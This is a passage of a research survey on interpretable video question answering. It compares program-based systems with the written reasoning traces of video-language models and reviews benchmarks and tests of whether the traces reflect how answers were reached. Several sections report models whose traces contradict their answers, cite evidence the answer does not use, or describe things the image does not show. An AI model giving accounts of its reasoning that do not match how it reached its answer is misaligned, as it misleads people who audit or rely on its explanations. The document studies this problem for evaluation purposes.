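ViperGPT, which writes Python programs, applied this approach to video but relied on tools for single images. *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering with Procedural Programs* (Choudhury, Niinuma and colleagues, 2023) extended ViperGPT's code into ProViQ, which has tools for whole videos. GPT-3.5 writes ProViQ's programs from a description of the tools and a few examples.

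| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| filter_object | the frames in which a detector finds the named object |
| filter_property | the frames for which an image model answers "yes" to a question |
| find | a cropped picture of the named object each time it appears |
| video_query | the most common answer when an image model gets the same question about every frame |
| get_caption, get_summary, get_script | a description, a summary or a transcript |
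| choose_option | a language model's choice among the candidate answers, based on text from earlier steps |

For a question about the color of the jacket on a skier in orange pants, the program is:

```
clip = video.filter_object("skier with orange pants")
jackets = clip.find("jacket")
answer = jackets.video_query("What color jacket is this?")
```

ProViQ usually uses 60 frames per video. Suppose the detector finds the skier in 12 of them, and each of those frames shows one jacket. Then `clip` holds 12 frames and `jackets` holds 12 cropped images. If the image model outputs "red" for nine of them and "orange" for three, the program returns "red". A person can look at the frames, the crops and the model's output for each crop.

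They can also find a flaw in the program without watching any video. `filter_object` keeps whole frames, so `find("jacket")` returns every jacket in those frames, including other skiers' jackets. If two people in blue jackets stand beside the skier in all 12 frames, "blue" gets 24 votes and wins, even though every tool worked correctly. A better program would crop each frame to the skier before looking for the jacket.

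ProViQ did well for a system with no training on the benchmarks. It scored 50.7% on iVQA, a set of questions about instructional videos, where FrozenBiLM scored 26.8% without such training. On NExT-QA, it scored 63.8%, compared with ViperGPT's 60.0%. On MSRVTT-QA, it scored 22.1%, well below STAIR, which had trained on that dataset.

### What separately trained tools improve

A program for the cooking question could use the same tools. The following is a simplified illustration:

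```
cooking = video.filter_property("Is the person cooking?")
later = video.frames[cooking.end:]
watching = later.filter_property("Is the person watching something?")
answer = watching.video_query("What is the person watching?")
```

The second line always keeps the frames that come after the cooking ends, as a symbolic executor would, whereas STAIR's Temporal module has to learn to do so.

The tools also aren't trained together on final answers, so one tool can't learn to do another's task, as the find module did with filter's in Subramanian and colleagues' networks. Developers can measure each tool's accuracy separately and replace a tool if a better one appears. Gupta and Kembhavi estimated, for example, that a better question-answering model could improve VisProg's results on NLVR2 by up to 24%.

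Causal dependence is also easier to test, because a tester can change `cooking.end` and rerun the remaining lines without constructing a vector that the next module will accept.

Leakage is still possible when the value is a picture. A crop of a jacket may include part of a ski slope or a team logo, and the next model may use either to guess the color. A person checking the crop can see everything the model receives but can't tell which parts it used.

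Exact values can also make a program fragile. If the thirty-second cooking video is divided into 60 frames, the cooking is in frames 1 to 20, the television in 21 to 40 and the dishwashing in 41 to 60. If the image model mistakes the washing of a pan in frame 57 for cooking, `cooking.end` is 57, and the rest of the program never receives a frame with the television. One wrong frame out of 60 ruins the answer, although the mistake is easy to find. *MoReVQA* (Min, Buch and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure on a question about a cat. A condition in the generated program was met too early, on irrelevant frames, so the program took its information from the wrong part of the video.

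### When one step does most of the reasoning

ProViQ's video_query accepts any question, so a program could be a single line that passes the original question to it. Such a program would be easy to read but wouldn't show how the answer was reached. Choudhury and colleagues tested how accuracy changed with the tools available to the programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tools available | TGIF-QA | MSVD-QA | iVQA | ActivityNet-QA | NExT-QA |
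|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions about a single frame | 62.1 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 49.3 |
| video_query | 63.4 | 37.8 | 46.5 | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| all tools | 66.1 | 37.5 | 50.7 | 42.3 | 64.6 |

On TGIF-QA, which uses animated images a few seconds long, asking about a single frame worked almost as well as using all the tools. The other tools helped much more on ActivityNet-QA and NExT-QA, whose videos are longer. But on NExT-QA, captions alone accounted for about eight points of the gain. A language model reads these captions and chooses an answer, which adds another step whose reasoning isn't visible.

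Min and colleagues compared programs with a simpler method. It describes every sampled frame in words and gives the descriptions to a language model, which answers the question. They upgraded ViperGPT so that both methods used the same underlying models.

| System | NExT-QA | iVQA | EgoSchema | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language model without the video | 48.5 | 15.0 | 41.0 | – |
| upgraded ViperGPT | 64.0 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 37.1 |
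| captions of every frame | 66.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| MoReVQA | 69.2 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 45.3 |

Captions beat programs on all four benchmarks, but only narrowly on EgoSchema. Min and colleagues blame ViperGPT's planning, since ViperGPT has to write the whole program before it receives any information from the video.

MoReVQA plans in three stages. The first identifies the events in the question and their order. The second finds the frames that show those events, and the third uses an image model to answer smaller questions about those frames. Each stage writes its results to a shared memory, which the next stage reads. A final language model then receives these results together with captions of 16 frames from across the video.

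A person can read the whole memory, but the final model may answer from the general captions alone. This resembles the extract-answer shortcut in text networks, where one module could predict the answer without the others.

One of Min and colleagues' experiments gives a rough idea of how much the middle stage matters. When they replaced the frames that MoReVQA had found with the middle frame of the video, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.3% on NExT-QA and from 60.9% to 56.9% on iVQA. The choice of frames therefore made little difference to overall accuracy on NExT-QA, though it may have made some individual answers right and others wrong.

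The frames are still useful evidence for an auditor. On NExT-GQA, 31.0% of MoReVQA's answers were both correct and supported by a time span that passed the benchmark's test, compared with 16.6% for SeViLA, which was trained on annotated time spans.

General models can also serve as a fallback. When a ViperGPT program crashes, an image model answers the original question instead. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instructs the language model to write a similar fallback into the program itself, so that the code asks an image model the original question if it can't find an answer. A display of the steps therefore has to show when a fallback was used, or people may study a program that didn't produce the answer.

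### Wrong logic or wrong perception?

A wrong answer can come from a program that splits the question badly or from a tool that misreads the image. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 samples for each of VisProg's tasks. Wrong programs were the leading cause of errors on GQA, affecting 16% of samples. For labeling and editing images, the main problems were in the modules that supplied names and selected regions.

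Choudhury and colleagues made a similar check on video, using 100 samples from each dataset they examined. On TVQA, which has questions about television shows, most of ProViQ's mistakes came from the programs, which often searched the speech transcript for the answer to a visual question. On datasets with short videos, wrong tool outputs and faulty labels were more common. On iVQA, the program often produced the right answer, but the system then matched it to the wrong entry in a fixed list.

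*VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes 58% of errors to program logic in a preliminary evaluation of programs for images. In a later check of 100 examples from each of three datasets, the share ranged from 49% to 62%. Most of NS-VideoQA's errors came from imperfect labels instead, since perfect labels removed them. One likely reason for the difference is that NS-VideoQA's programs follow a limited set of known patterns, whereas a language model writing Python can combine tools in many wrong ways.

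These figures come from older code-writing models. Current models write much better code, so logic probably causes a smaller share of errors today. But better coding doesn't resolve ambiguity in a question, such as whether "before" requires the first action to have finished.

Auditors also have to check the two kinds of error differently. Someone who reads Python can find the jacket mistake in the skier program without the video, but they have to watch the frames that filter_property rejected to find out whether it missed a period of cooking.

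### Right answers from wrong programs

Wu and colleagues also directly counted wrong programs that gave right answers. They used CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, to produce programs for about 40,000 questions or phrases from each of four image datasets. They kept the programs whose results matched the correct answers, then checked 100 of them by hand for each dataset. The third column is calculated from their totals.

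| Dataset | Kind of answer | Programs with a matching answer | Wrong programs among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | a number | 57% | 13% |
| GQA | a word or phrase | 45% | 16% |
| RefCOCO | a box around an object | 47% | 19% |
| NLVR2 | true or false | 56% | 40% |

With 100 programs per dataset, each figure in the last column could be off by seven to ten percentage points, but NLVR2 still stands out. It has only two possible answers, so a wrong program has a good chance of giving the right one. If the sample is typical, about 23% of all NLVR2 programs were wrong but still gave the right answer.

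The skier program shows that this can happen with other kinds of answer. If everyone on the slope wears red, the program returns "red", and a reader can't tell from the result that it counted the wrong people's jackets. It would fail on a video in which the jacket colors differ.

Choudhury and colleagues classified only ProViQ's failures, so their study gives no comparable figure for video. Many of AGQA's questions have yes/no answers, so chance matches are likely there too.

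### Automatic checks

Wu and colleagues used execution records to build VDebugger, which consists of a critic and a refiner. The critic reads a program along with a record of each line that ran and how the variables changed. It classifies the program as correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, marks the faulty part. The refiner then rewrites that part. In one example, a program was meant to check whether some skiers' jackets were the same color. Its `colors` variable held two different values, but the program returned "yes". The critic detected the contradiction and marked the last line.

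The critic provides some evidence that intermediate results make programs easier to check, at least for a model. It judged 74.1% of programs correctly on average with the execution record, compared with 66.5% without it. The difference was largest on TallyQA's counting questions, where its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 72.1%.

On GQA, VDebugger's critic correctly judged whether a program was right or wrong 73.9% of the time, but always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 57%, because only 43.1% of the programs' answers were correct. Repairing programs was harder, and the refiner fixed between 10% and 57% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset. VDebugger raised GQA accuracy by 3.2 points, to 46.3%. It also works only from text, so it can't compare a detector's output with the image. If a detector misses a skier and the remaining values agree with one another, the critic's input contains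 no sign of the error.

PropTest, a method by Koo and colleagues, checks the final output instead. Before writing the program, a language model writes tests that any reasonable answer should pass. For "What appliance is above the bananas?", the tests check that the answer is text, has one or two words and names a type of appliance. If the output fails a test, an image model answers the original question.

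On GQA, this raised accuracy by six points over ViperGPT, to 46.1%, when Llama 3 8B wrote the code. Running the tests contributed little to the gain, since accuracy was still 45.8% when Koo and colleagues kept the tests in the instructions for writing the program but didn't run them. The tests seem to have helped mainly by clarifying what kind of answer the program should return.

The tests rejected 1,001 of about 12,600 outputs. Since more than half of the outputs were wrong, the tests caught at most about 15% of the wrong ones. Wrong outputs can still pass. In the appliance example, "toaster" passes every test even if the picture shows a microwave, and a wrong "yes" passes a test that only requires "yes" or "no".

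PropTest's answers were more accurate than ViperGPT's, but fewer of them came from a program that a person could inspect. On GQA, an error triggered the fallback for 10.0% of questions with PropTest, compared with 3.3% with ViperGPT. On RefCOCO+, where the task is to locate an object from a description, the share was 19.8% with PropTest and 7.6% with ViperGPT.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, use similar checks to label written reasoning. Their method, SVIP, writes a program in blocks, runs each block and converts it into a written reasoning step. Each step gets three labels:

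| Label | What the check establishes |
|---|---|
| relevance | the block ran without an error |
| logic | the block passed tests like PropTest's |
| attribute | the tool's output passed a cross-check with other models |

The checks confirm less than their names suggest. A block can run without error and still be irrelevant to the question, and a wrong value can pass a format check. Gao and colleagues report 83% similarity between SVIP's labels and human labels, but they measured it on examples that had already been selected.

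They then trained a model to judge reasoning steps, using 20,000 labeled steps about images and videos. On new steps, it matched the relevance label 92.3% of the time, but the logic label only 61.0% and the attribute label 58.9%. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 54.7% on logic and 56.8% on attributes. An auditor needs to know whether the reasoning and the perception were right, and this was much harder to judge than whether the code ran.

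### Programs with a tested scope

Most of these systems write a new program for every question, so nobody has tested that program on other inputs. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) instead stores one program for each type of visual puzzle, such as mazes or jigsaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the program, runs it on labeled training images and revises it based on the errors.

VisualCoding then works out when to trust the program. Along with its answer, the program returns diagnostic values, such as how strongly a pattern repeats. A scope rule uses these values to accept or reject the answer. The system looks for the rule g that accepts the most training images,

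maximize Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(g), subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(g)c<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(g) ≥ τ and Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(g) ≥ n,

where s<sub>i</sub>(g) is 1 if the rule accepts the answer for image i, c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that answer is correct, τ is the lowest acceptable accuracy and n is the smallest acceptable number of images. Suppose there are 40 training images and τ is 0.95. A rule that accepts 30 answers, 29 of them correct, has an accuracy of 97% and qualifies if n is 30 or less. A rule that accepts all 40 answers, 34 of them correct, reaches only 85% and doesn't.

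If the rule accepts a stored program's answer on a new image, that answer is final. If the rule rejects it, an ordinary agent with visual tools answers instead. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, VisualCoding raised average accuracy on four image benchmarks from 66.8% to 76.1%. On TIR-Bench, one of the four, the agent alone had failed 194 questions in all four attempts. The stored programs supplied the final answer to 88 of these questions and got 81 right.

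Liu and colleagues also tested having a model write the final answer after receiving the program's result. On 268 TIR-Bench questions, the model turned ten correct results into wrong answers and corrected four wrong ones. On 71 questions from another benchmark, MIRA, it made seven correct results wrong and corrected one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that it is better to return the computed result directly. Doing so also ensures that the answer comes from the program a person can inspect.

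A stored program is much more practical to audit than a new program written for each question, because someone can read it once and test it on many images to measure its accuracy within its scope. However, an image can satisfy the scope rule and still differ from the training images in a way that matters. Answers from the fallback agent are also no easier to check than before.

VisualCoding has only been applied to still images, mostly puzzles whose parts a program can measure. AGQA would suit a test on video because its questions follow fixed patterns and the correct result of each step is available. One program could handle every question about what someone watched after an action. However, recognizing an action such as cooking in a dim kitchen is harder than measuring the walls of a maze.

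## Are the written reasoning traces of current video models a substitute?

Large language models that accept video don't need a program to answer a question. Many write a reasoning trace first, which is text presented as their reasoning, and then give an answer. For the cooking question, a trace might read:

`The person cooks from second 0 to second 10. They then watch a television until second 20. So the answer is television.`

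This covers the same steps as STAIR's Localize, Temporal and Filter modules, but the model arrives at its answer differently. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, so the probability that it writes trace c and then answer a is

p(c, a | v, q) = p(c | v, q) × p(a | v, q, c),

where v is the video and q is the question. The last factor includes the trace, but also the video and the question. A model may learn to base its answer on the trace, but nothing in the architecture forces it to. It could guess "television" from the word "watch" and write a trace that fits. On AGQA, STAIR's classifier receives only the top module's output, although that vector can contain more than its readout shows.

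### When the trace and the answer disagree

Sometimes a model's trace supports one option, but the model answers with another. *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how many transactions Visa handles in a day. Two models, Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1, chose option A in their traces and then answered E. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) reports similar contradictions on CLEVRER's videos of colliding objects.

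Maaz and colleagues measure this with Think–Answer Consistency (TAC):

TAC = right answers whose trace reaches the same answer / all right answers

Another language model extracts the conclusion from each trace. A second measure, the Video Attention Score (VAS), also uses a language model, which rates how concretely a trace refers to the video, for example by mentioning colors, positions or times. Despite its name, VAS doesn't measure the video model's attention. The model that rates the trace has no access to the video, so an invented detail can score as well as a real one.

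The table gives averages, in percent, over 11 benchmarks. All five models build on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that was a generation old by late 2025.

| Model | TAC | VAS | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 51.0 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 76.8 | 48.9 | 50.3 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 78.2 | 48.9 | 51.1 |
| VideoRFT | 79.5 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Video-R2 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 53.0 |

About 26% of Video-R1's correct answers came after a reasoning trace that did not lead to the same answer, so checking those traces would not verify the answers. On VSI-Bench, a spatial reasoning benchmark, the figure was 48%.

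### How Video-R2 learns to be consistent

Video-R2's training starts with 10,467 example traces that refer to specific times in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated them after receiving the correct answers. The next stage uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on 4,804 harder questions. The model generates eight responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

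The score has three equally weighted parts. One rewards a right answer, one rewards the correct format, and the third is the temporal alignment reward (TAR):

TAR = g × matched claims / all timed claims in the trace

A claim matches if Gemini's trace contains a similar claim about a time within two seconds of it. The factor g is 1 if the trace and the answer agree and 0 if they don't. If three of a trace's four timed claims match, TAR is 0.75, but it falls to 0 if the answer contradicts the trace.

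Maaz and colleagues tested the model after adding each part of the training.

| Training | Right answers | TAC | VAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, but told to reason first | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| example traces | 48.9 | 96.8 | 69.7 |
| and rewards for answer and format | 52.3 | 76.8 | 68.0 |
| and rewards for matching times | 52.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| and the consistency factor g (Video-R2) | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |
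| separate reward for consistency instead of g | 49.3 | 98.4 | 74.5 |

The third VAS figure was recalculated from the published averages for two groups of benchmarks. The published overall figure, 61.5, repeats the average for one group and makes the later gain look much larger than it was.

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy but lowered consistency by 20 points. The consistency factor recovered only about four of those points. A separate reward for consistency brought TAC close to 100%, but accuracy fell below the 51.9% that Qwen2.5-VL reached without a trace. VAS rose at the same time, so traces can seem more grounded in the video while the answers get worse.

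Even a TAC of 100% would not show that Video-R2's answers came from its traces. The model learned to imitate example traces that Gemini had written to fit known answers.

Writing a trace can also make answers less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL lost 4.6 points when Maaz and colleagues told it to reason first, and *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) says that such losses are common on video. In *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026) required two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to write at least five reasoning steps. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 51.8% under the stricter of their two methods for reading answers, or to 53.3% under the looser one. The larger model's accuracy fell by two to five points, which could be due to chance.

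The traces reflected the video. When Fan and colleagues substituted a different video, most of the wording in the traces changed, as did about 60% of the smaller model's answers. But the new video could have changed the trace and the answer separately, so this test does not show that the answers depended on the traces.

### Checking written steps against still images

A trace can agree with its answer and still describe things the input doesn't show. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a step perceptually faithful if the image supports it. It uses "behavioral faithfulness" for whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper's method measures only perceptual faithfulness, and only on still images.

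For each step, a language model lists the objects mentioned. One image model estimates the probability p that an object is present, and a detector tries to locate it with confidence d. The combined confidence is

c = 0.7p + 0.3d

An object scores 1 if c is above 0.6, 0 if c is below 0.4, and c itself in between. A step's score is the average of its objects' scores, and a trace's score is the average of its steps' scores. For example, if p is 0.9 and d is 0.5, c is 0.78 and the object scores 1.

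Li and colleagues also use these checks while the model is reasoning. If a step scores too low, the model receives the evidence and rewrites the step before continuing. This raised average perceptual faithfulness in three models by 6 to 11 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The paper's reported gain of "up to 24%" matches a comparison with a different prompting method. One model, InternVL, scored 33.0% with that method and 56.9% with the checks.

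The same kind of check was used both to guide the rewriting and to grade the result, so some of the gain may come from satisfying the checkers. The checks also mainly test whether objects exist and where they are. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model calls a bicycle yellow because a yellow bus is nearby, and a check for a bicycle would miss that error.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of still images that differ in known ways, such as a missing object or a changed color. It describes two failure modes. In perceptual blindness, the model pays little attention to the changed region and guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, the model attends to the right region but describes something else in its text.

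GLM-4.5V detected that two images differed 92.5% of the time, the highest rate among the 12 models, but scored only 58.3% for matching its reasoning to the visual evidence. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 82.0% and 39.3% on the same two measures. Lv and colleagues interpret this gap as "seeing but lying". A simpler explanation is that noticing a difference is easier than describing it correctly. The paper's attention maps are better evidence that the models perceive something other than what they report, though attention to a region doesn't prove that the model recognized what was there.

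When asked whether the two images in a pair were the same and, separately, whether they were different, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. Several open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones.

### A marked region for every step

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Reasoning Tracer*, require more than text. For each object in its reasoning, a model has to mark the exact pixels the object covers in a still image. The benchmark has 304 examples with human-checked masks, and two scores for the reasoning:

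- Logic Quality is the share of the required objects that the model marks with an overlap above 0.5.
- Visual Quality is the average overlap for the objects that it marks successfully.

Suppose a question requires comparing three telephone booths, and the model marks only one, with an overlap of 0.9. Its Logic Quality is 33% and its Visual Quality is 90%, so Visual Quality can be high even when most of the reasoning is missing.

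| Model | Logic Quality | Visual Quality | Overlap for the answer's object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a segmentation tool | 33.0 | 87.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with a segmentation tool | 14.7 | 91.7 | 51.7 |
| R-Sa2VA-Qwen3VL-4B, trained for the task | 66.3 | 87.3 | 59.5 |

The trained model marked twice as many of the required objects as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer Gemini models have since replaced. But Logic Quality doesn't penalize extra masks, so marking more objects can raise the score but not lower it. And a mask, like a written step, may not affect the answer.

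### Scoring video traces by fixed rules

*VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a video benchmark of 1,000 questions about directions, routes and the order of actions. Like AGQA, it calculates both the answers and the correct steps from existing annotations. Models fill in a fixed format instead of writing freely, so ordinary code can check each step. The last column is calculated from the other two.

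| Model | Right answers (%) | Right answers with a fully correct trace (%) | Share of right answers with a fully correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.9 | 9.3 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8 | 19.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarded for answers | 52.3 | 22.2 | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarded for answers and steps | 55.8 | 22.9 | 41% |

Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% of right answers came with at least one missing, extra, wrong or misplaced step. This standard is strict, since a single mistake in a long route counts as a failure. On the 434 questions that both trained models answered correctly, rewarding the steps raised the share of fully correct traces only slightly, from 47.9% to 52.8%.

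A correct trace isn't always evidence that the model followed the video. Ma and colleagues took questions that the last model in the table had answered correctly, gave it its own answers, and had it write the traces again. The new traces were fully correct 44.4% of the time with the video and 36.4% of the time without it. So for many questions, the model can reconstruct the steps from the answer without seeing the video.

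A better test uses questions whose answers don't reveal the steps. When the same question and answer applied to several routes, the model got 30% of the movements right with the video and none without it. Ma and colleagues state that their scores measure whether the written steps are correct, not whether those steps caused the answer.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Some video models include times, and sometimes bounding boxes, in their traces. A reader can check these more easily than a general description, but they may be of little use. *SER* (2026) gives examples of one such model, Open-o3-Video, answering plausibly but citing irrelevant times. If asked when an action happens, the model often gives a time range that covers nearly the whole clip.

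In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to cite a time span and a box for every step. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many right answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

| What they blacked out | Right answers that became wrong (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|
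| cited boxes, CLEVRER | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| cited boxes, NExT-QA | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| cited objects or people in every frame, NExT-QA | 10.2 | 5.5 |

On NExT-QA, removing the cited boxes had hardly more effect than removing random ones, although most of the cited boxes matched what a detector found. One reason is that a citation usually covered two of the 16 frames, while the object or person was visible in about 14, so a model could find the same evidence in another frame. Blacking out the object or person throughout the video had a much larger effect. A test that removes only the cited box can therefore underestimate how much the answer depends on the object or person named in the trace.

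Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, avoided this repetition by inserting a short clip of an action into a long, unrelated video. Each of their 725 questions can be answered only from the inserted clip. They deleted the time span that a model cited and compared the effect with deleting random spans of the same length. Their measure is

ReGAP = average of [logit(p<sub>random</sub>) − logit(p<sub>cited</sub>)] / τ,

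where p<sub>random</sub> and p<sub>cited</sub> are the probabilities of the model's original answer after each kind of deletion, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing by τ, the average size of the model's logits on the full videos, adjusts for how confident the model usually is.

Suppose τ is 2.2 and the probability is 0.9 after random deletions. If deleting the cited span lowers it to 0.5, ReGAP is 1. If deleting the span lowers it only to 0.88, ReGAP is about 0.09, which means the cited span hardly matters.

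Shu and colleagues tested ten models that cite time spans. One of them, from *Video-o3* (2026), looks again at selected parts of the video while it reasons. The table shows four of the ten, along with the model they build on and a version that Shu and colleagues trained.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Spans that locate the evidence (%) | ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2 | 46.0 | 0.60 |
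| VideoChat-R1.5 | 61.7 | 47.1 | 0.44 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8 | 42.9 | 0.27 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1 | 17.5 | −0.01 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on necessary evidence | 59.4 | 68.1 | 1.07 |

Nine of the ten models depended less on their cited spans than the general model they were built on did. The exception, Video-o3, depended on them only slightly more. Learning to cite evidence therefore usually made the citations less informative about the answer.

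Shu and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data, because models can answer many of the examples without the marked span. They kept only examples that two other models answered correctly from the span alone and incorrectly without it. About 10% of a sample of existing training data passed this test. Training on 20,000 new examples that passed it raised ReGAP from 0.60 to 1.07, while training on 20,000 unfiltered examples lowered it to 0.42.

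Dependence on the cited spans also varied with the reward. Further training that rewarded right answers reduced it, and training that rewarded only the spans' location increased it. The reduction resembles the drop in Video-R2's consistency when training began to reward answers. If a correct guess earns the reward, training does little to make the model use its trace.

### Changing what the model has written

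These deletions don't show whether the answer depends on the words in the trace, so Shu and colleagues also edited the written times. They chose 128 questions on which three models had all cited the wrong part of the video, replaced the times with the correct ones, and let each model continue from there.

The correction raised accuracy by 22.6 percentage points for a model trained on necessary evidence and then rewarded for locating it. Video-Thinker gained only 1.6 points, about the same as with random times, so its answers barely depended on the times in its trace.

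For models that crop the video and look again, the researchers corrected the crop instead, using 103 questions. Their own model gained 21.4 points. Video-o3 gained 3.4, even though it had the highest ReGAP of the ten existing models, so depending on the cited frames doesn't guarantee that a correction will fix a wrong answer.

These edits are close to the intervention test for modules, but none of the replacements were false. An edit can also change an answer because the model follows any text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) edits written reasoning about still medical images and adds controls for this effect.

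A trace is more informative when the answer depends more strongly on it, but mistakes in the trace then do more harm. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes traces in which the model invents a visual detail, such as a man holding a red ball, and then reasons logically from it to a wrong answer. Module networks face the same trade-off.

### How traces compare with module results

| | STAIR's module results | Written traces |
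|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | those that split into its 16 kinds of module | almost any question |
| Accuracy of steps | Filter's top name is right 25% of the time | Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 53% of the required steps in VideoVera |
| Scoring a step | code compares it with the correct result | code can score a fixed format, but free text usually needs another model |
| Does the answer have to depend on the step? | it depends on the module's vector, but not necessarily on the name shown | no |

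The accuracy figures come from different tasks, but current models are clearly better at perception. On Charades-STA, which uses videos from the same collection as AGQA, *Video-o3* reports an average overlap of 60.7% between predicted and correct time spans. Localize's overlap on AGQA was 23%, by a somewhat stricter measure.

Written traces have an even bigger advantage in coverage. STAIR has no module for questions about why a person left the room or whether they seemed annoyed, but a written trace can include whatever evidence seems relevant. It can also include an assumption that a module would leave hidden, such as how the model interprets "before".

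I think these advantages make traces the better choice for most people who want an answer they can check. If a trace gives seconds 10 to 20 as the time when the person watches television, they can play those seconds and confirm it, even if the model wrote the sentence after reaching its answer.

Traces are a poor substitute when a developer wants to know why a model made a mistake. A fluent trace can make a guess look like careful reasoning, and Sieker and colleagues found that written explanations made faulty image systems seem more competent. A developer who corrects a false sentence in a trace may find that the model gives the same wrong answer, whereas in STAIR they at least know which vector the next module received and can replace it.
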